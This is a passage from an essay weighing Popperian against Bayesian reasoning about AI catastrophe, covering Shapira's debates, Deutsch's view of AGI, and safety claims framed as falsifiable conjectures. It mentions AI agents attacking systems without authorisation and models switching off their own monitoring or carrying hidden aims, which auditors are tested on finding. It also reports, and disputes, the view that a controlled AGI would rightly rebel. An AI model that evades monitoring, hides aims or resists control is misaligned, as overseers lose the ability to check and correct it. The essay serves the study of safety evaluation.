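The method works less well when two options survive criticism. Suppose a safety measure is worth buying if the risk of catastrophe is 5% but not if it is 0.38%. It is sound to argue that the measure may waste money and also that we may need it, and criticism can't settle the choice without some idea of how large the risk is. Masrani allows expected value as one kind of criticism, suited to cases with clear outcomes and many repeated trials. AI catastrophe isn't such a case, so he would have to make this choice without expected value.

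The method doesn't favour either side on AI. In 2020 Masrani wrote that Yudkowsky, Alexander and others had successfully criticised his decision to do nothing about unaligned AI, and that working on the problem was the most defensible choice. By 2024 he regarded the same danger as science fiction. Chugg wrote in an online discussion of longtermism that conjecturing about future problems, instead of working on real ones, is "actively harmful". This is an odd position for a Popperian. Popper valued conjecture because it lets us reject bad theories instead of dying from acting on them, which requires people to criticise a dangerous plan before they carry it out.

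### Shapira against Masrani and Chugg

Liron Shapira is a software entrepreneur who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*. Yudkowsky's writing persuaded him in 2007 that AI was likely to be disastrous. In 2024 he argued with Masrani and Chugg for about three hours without reaching the topic of superintelligence.

Shapira began by asking Chugg and Masrani for their P(doom). Chugg said that any number he gave would be a gut feeling that changed from day to day. Masrani refused on principle, and wouldn't say whether the chance of human extinction within a century was more than one in a million. Yet both would say how worried they were, and Masrani was willing to rate the strength of a belief from 1 to 10. Chugg agreed to risk $10 against Shapira's $1,000 on the coming US election. Part of the dispute is therefore about the word "probability", but the word matters because people compare and multiply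 probabilities, and they wouldn't multiply two ratings on a ten-point scale.

Shapira then described a drunk friend who tosses a coin ten times and announces that it always produces the exact sequence he got. The friend's theory is bold and hard to vary, whereas "the coin is fair" could easily be changed to "the coin lands heads 60% of the time". Shapira asked why a Popperian would prefer the fair-coin theory. Masrani wanted to toss the coin again. When Shapira ruled that out, Chugg said he could see no mechanism by which earlier tosses could affect later ones.

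Bayes' rule gives a precise answer. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 ways. Suppose your credence that someone has rigged the coin to repeat some fixed sequence is one in a million, spread equally over all 1,024. The tosses are 1,024 times as likely if the coin is rigged to repeat the friend's sequence as they are if it is fair, but that sequence started with only 1/1,024 of the one in a million. The two factors cancel, so you should be no more suspicious than before. The calculation relies on a judgment that rigged coins are rare, which comes from knowing how coins work. Shapira put his own credence that the coin was fair at about 97% and explained why. Chugg answered that he and Masrani were giving the same reasons without the number.

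They also judged forecasters differently, Shapira by calibration and Chugg mostly by discrimination. Shapira cited the prediction market Manifold, where about 68% of the events priced at 70% had happened. Masrani accepted that markets can be well calibrated up to a year ahead, but said this is easy when next year resembles this one. Chugg wanted superforecasters to become much more accurate. He said their typical Brier score of about 0.2 means they are right only 60% to 65% of the time. That estimate is too low, since a calibrated forecaster who was always equally confident would score 0.2 by being right about 72% of the time. Chugg is right that calibration alone is easy to achieve, but Shapira is right that nobody can be highly accurate about events that really are uncertain.

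Shapira's weakest inference was treating the market's record as evidence for the reasoning behind his own P(doom). A market combines many people's views, gets feedback within months and pays those who are right. One person's forecast of extinction has none of these advantages. Shapira also pointed out that a market can't price extinction, which leaves his own number without the support he claimed for it.

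Near the end he proposed a compromise in which Solomonoff induction would be the ideal and Popper's advice would be a good way for humans to approximate it. Masrani immediately rejected this because Popper's philosophy began as an attack on induction.

In a later episode of the podcast, one guest began with a P(doom) of about 3% and raised it to 8% after Shapira challenged his reasoning. A Popperian could object that a number which more than doubles in an hour was never worth much, while a Bayesian could reply that the change shows how far the criticism moved him. Shapira gives his own figure as 50% in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* (2026). But the three claims he defended in turn against audience members at a Berkeley conference that June can all be criticised without mentioning a probability. They were that godlike AI is coming soon, that people won't align the first such systems, and that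 even aligned ones would lead to a lethal outcome.

### Deutsch on minds and machines

Deutsch's theory of what minds are leads his followers to deny that anything like godlike AI is coming. A reader could accept either this theory or Popper's objections to probability without accepting the other.

Deutsch thinks AGI is possible, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, including a brain. He also thinks that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that can be understood. A machine might think faster than we do and remember more, but we could eventually understand any idea it had. People are universal explainers because they are creative, meaning they can guess at new explanations that aren't contained in any data. Darwin, for example, had to guess at natural selection because his observations of finches' beaks didn't contain the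 theory. According to Deutsch, nobody can program this ability yet because nobody understands how it works.

An AGI would also be a person, with a person's rights. Forcing it to obey would be slavery and would give it a reason to rebel. Deutsch believes that moral knowledge grows the way scientific knowledge does, and his followers infer that a mind far more knowledgeable than ours should also be morally better than us.

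Brett Hall, who explains Deutsch's philosophy online, applied these ideas to *AI 2027* in a long series of videos. The scenario extends measured trends into a period when AI makes its own discoveries, but by Popper's argument, nobody can foresee those discoveries. Critics who share Hall's view compare the hope that larger language models will become minds to the old belief that meat turns into maggots. They expect AI to remain a powerful tool until someone makes a philosophical breakthrough.

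This theory is less reassuring than it seems. Even if people could eventually understand anything an AI thought of, they might not understand it in time. A machine that thought a thousand times faster would do three years of thinking in about a day. We also can't infer from the theory when AGI will arrive. Deutsch himself wrote in 2012 that only a single idea might be missing, and by Popper's argument nobody can predict when someone will have it.

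The most testable claim is that language models can only recombine what is in their training data. In 2026, OpenAI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a result Shapira covered on his podcast. Nobody had published a disproof for a model to copy. Deutsch's followers can fairly reply that Erdős posed the problem, that mathematics has unusually clear standards for checking answers, and that disproving a conjecture is very different from explaining the origin of species. But if they set a new condition after every success, their theory becomes easy to vary, which is the fault Deutsch finds in bad explanations. Popper would have wanted them to say in advance what an AI would have to do to prove them wrong.

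An AI also doesn't need to be creative in Deutsch's sense to be dangerous. The agents that kept attacking computer systems without authorisation in 2026 did so whether or not they counted as persons. Critical rationalism holds that any mind can be mistaken about anything, which presumably includes an AGI's views on right and wrong. People have taken centuries of argument to correct moral errors, and a very powerful AI could do irreversible harm before anyone persuaded it that it was wrong.

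### Safety claims as conjectures

The two philosophies are easier to combine in practice than Masrani's answer to the truce suggests. Gelman, for example, fits a model by Bayesian methods and then tries to show that it is wrong. AI developers could treat the claim that a system is safe as a conjecture and have people with no stake in the result try to refute it, as Navaie recommends.

Popper's advice to make claims that can be refuted would improve claims about AI safety. "This model won't try to switch off its monitoring, even when it has the chance and a reason to" is a better claim than "This model is safe," which rules out almost nothing. Testers would know what to look for, and a single attempt would refute the claim.

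If the testers find nothing, that is evidence of safety only to the extent that the test was severe, and measuring severity requires probabilities. Researchers can estimate it by planting hidden aims in some models and seeing how often testers find them, as Anthropic did with its four teams in 2025. Suppose testers never raise a false alarm and find 90% of planted aims. A clean result is then ten times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, and would raise a credence in safety from 50% to 91%. If they find only 10%, a clean result would raise it only to 53%. A Popperian can accept the detection rates, because they come from counting, but still refuse to assign the initial 50%.

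The numbers also show how many tests a claim can survive and still be false. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent trials, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model facing the same situation a million times a day would fail about 300 times a day. The limit applies only if the model behaves in use as it did in the trials, which is another conjecture that someone should try to refute.
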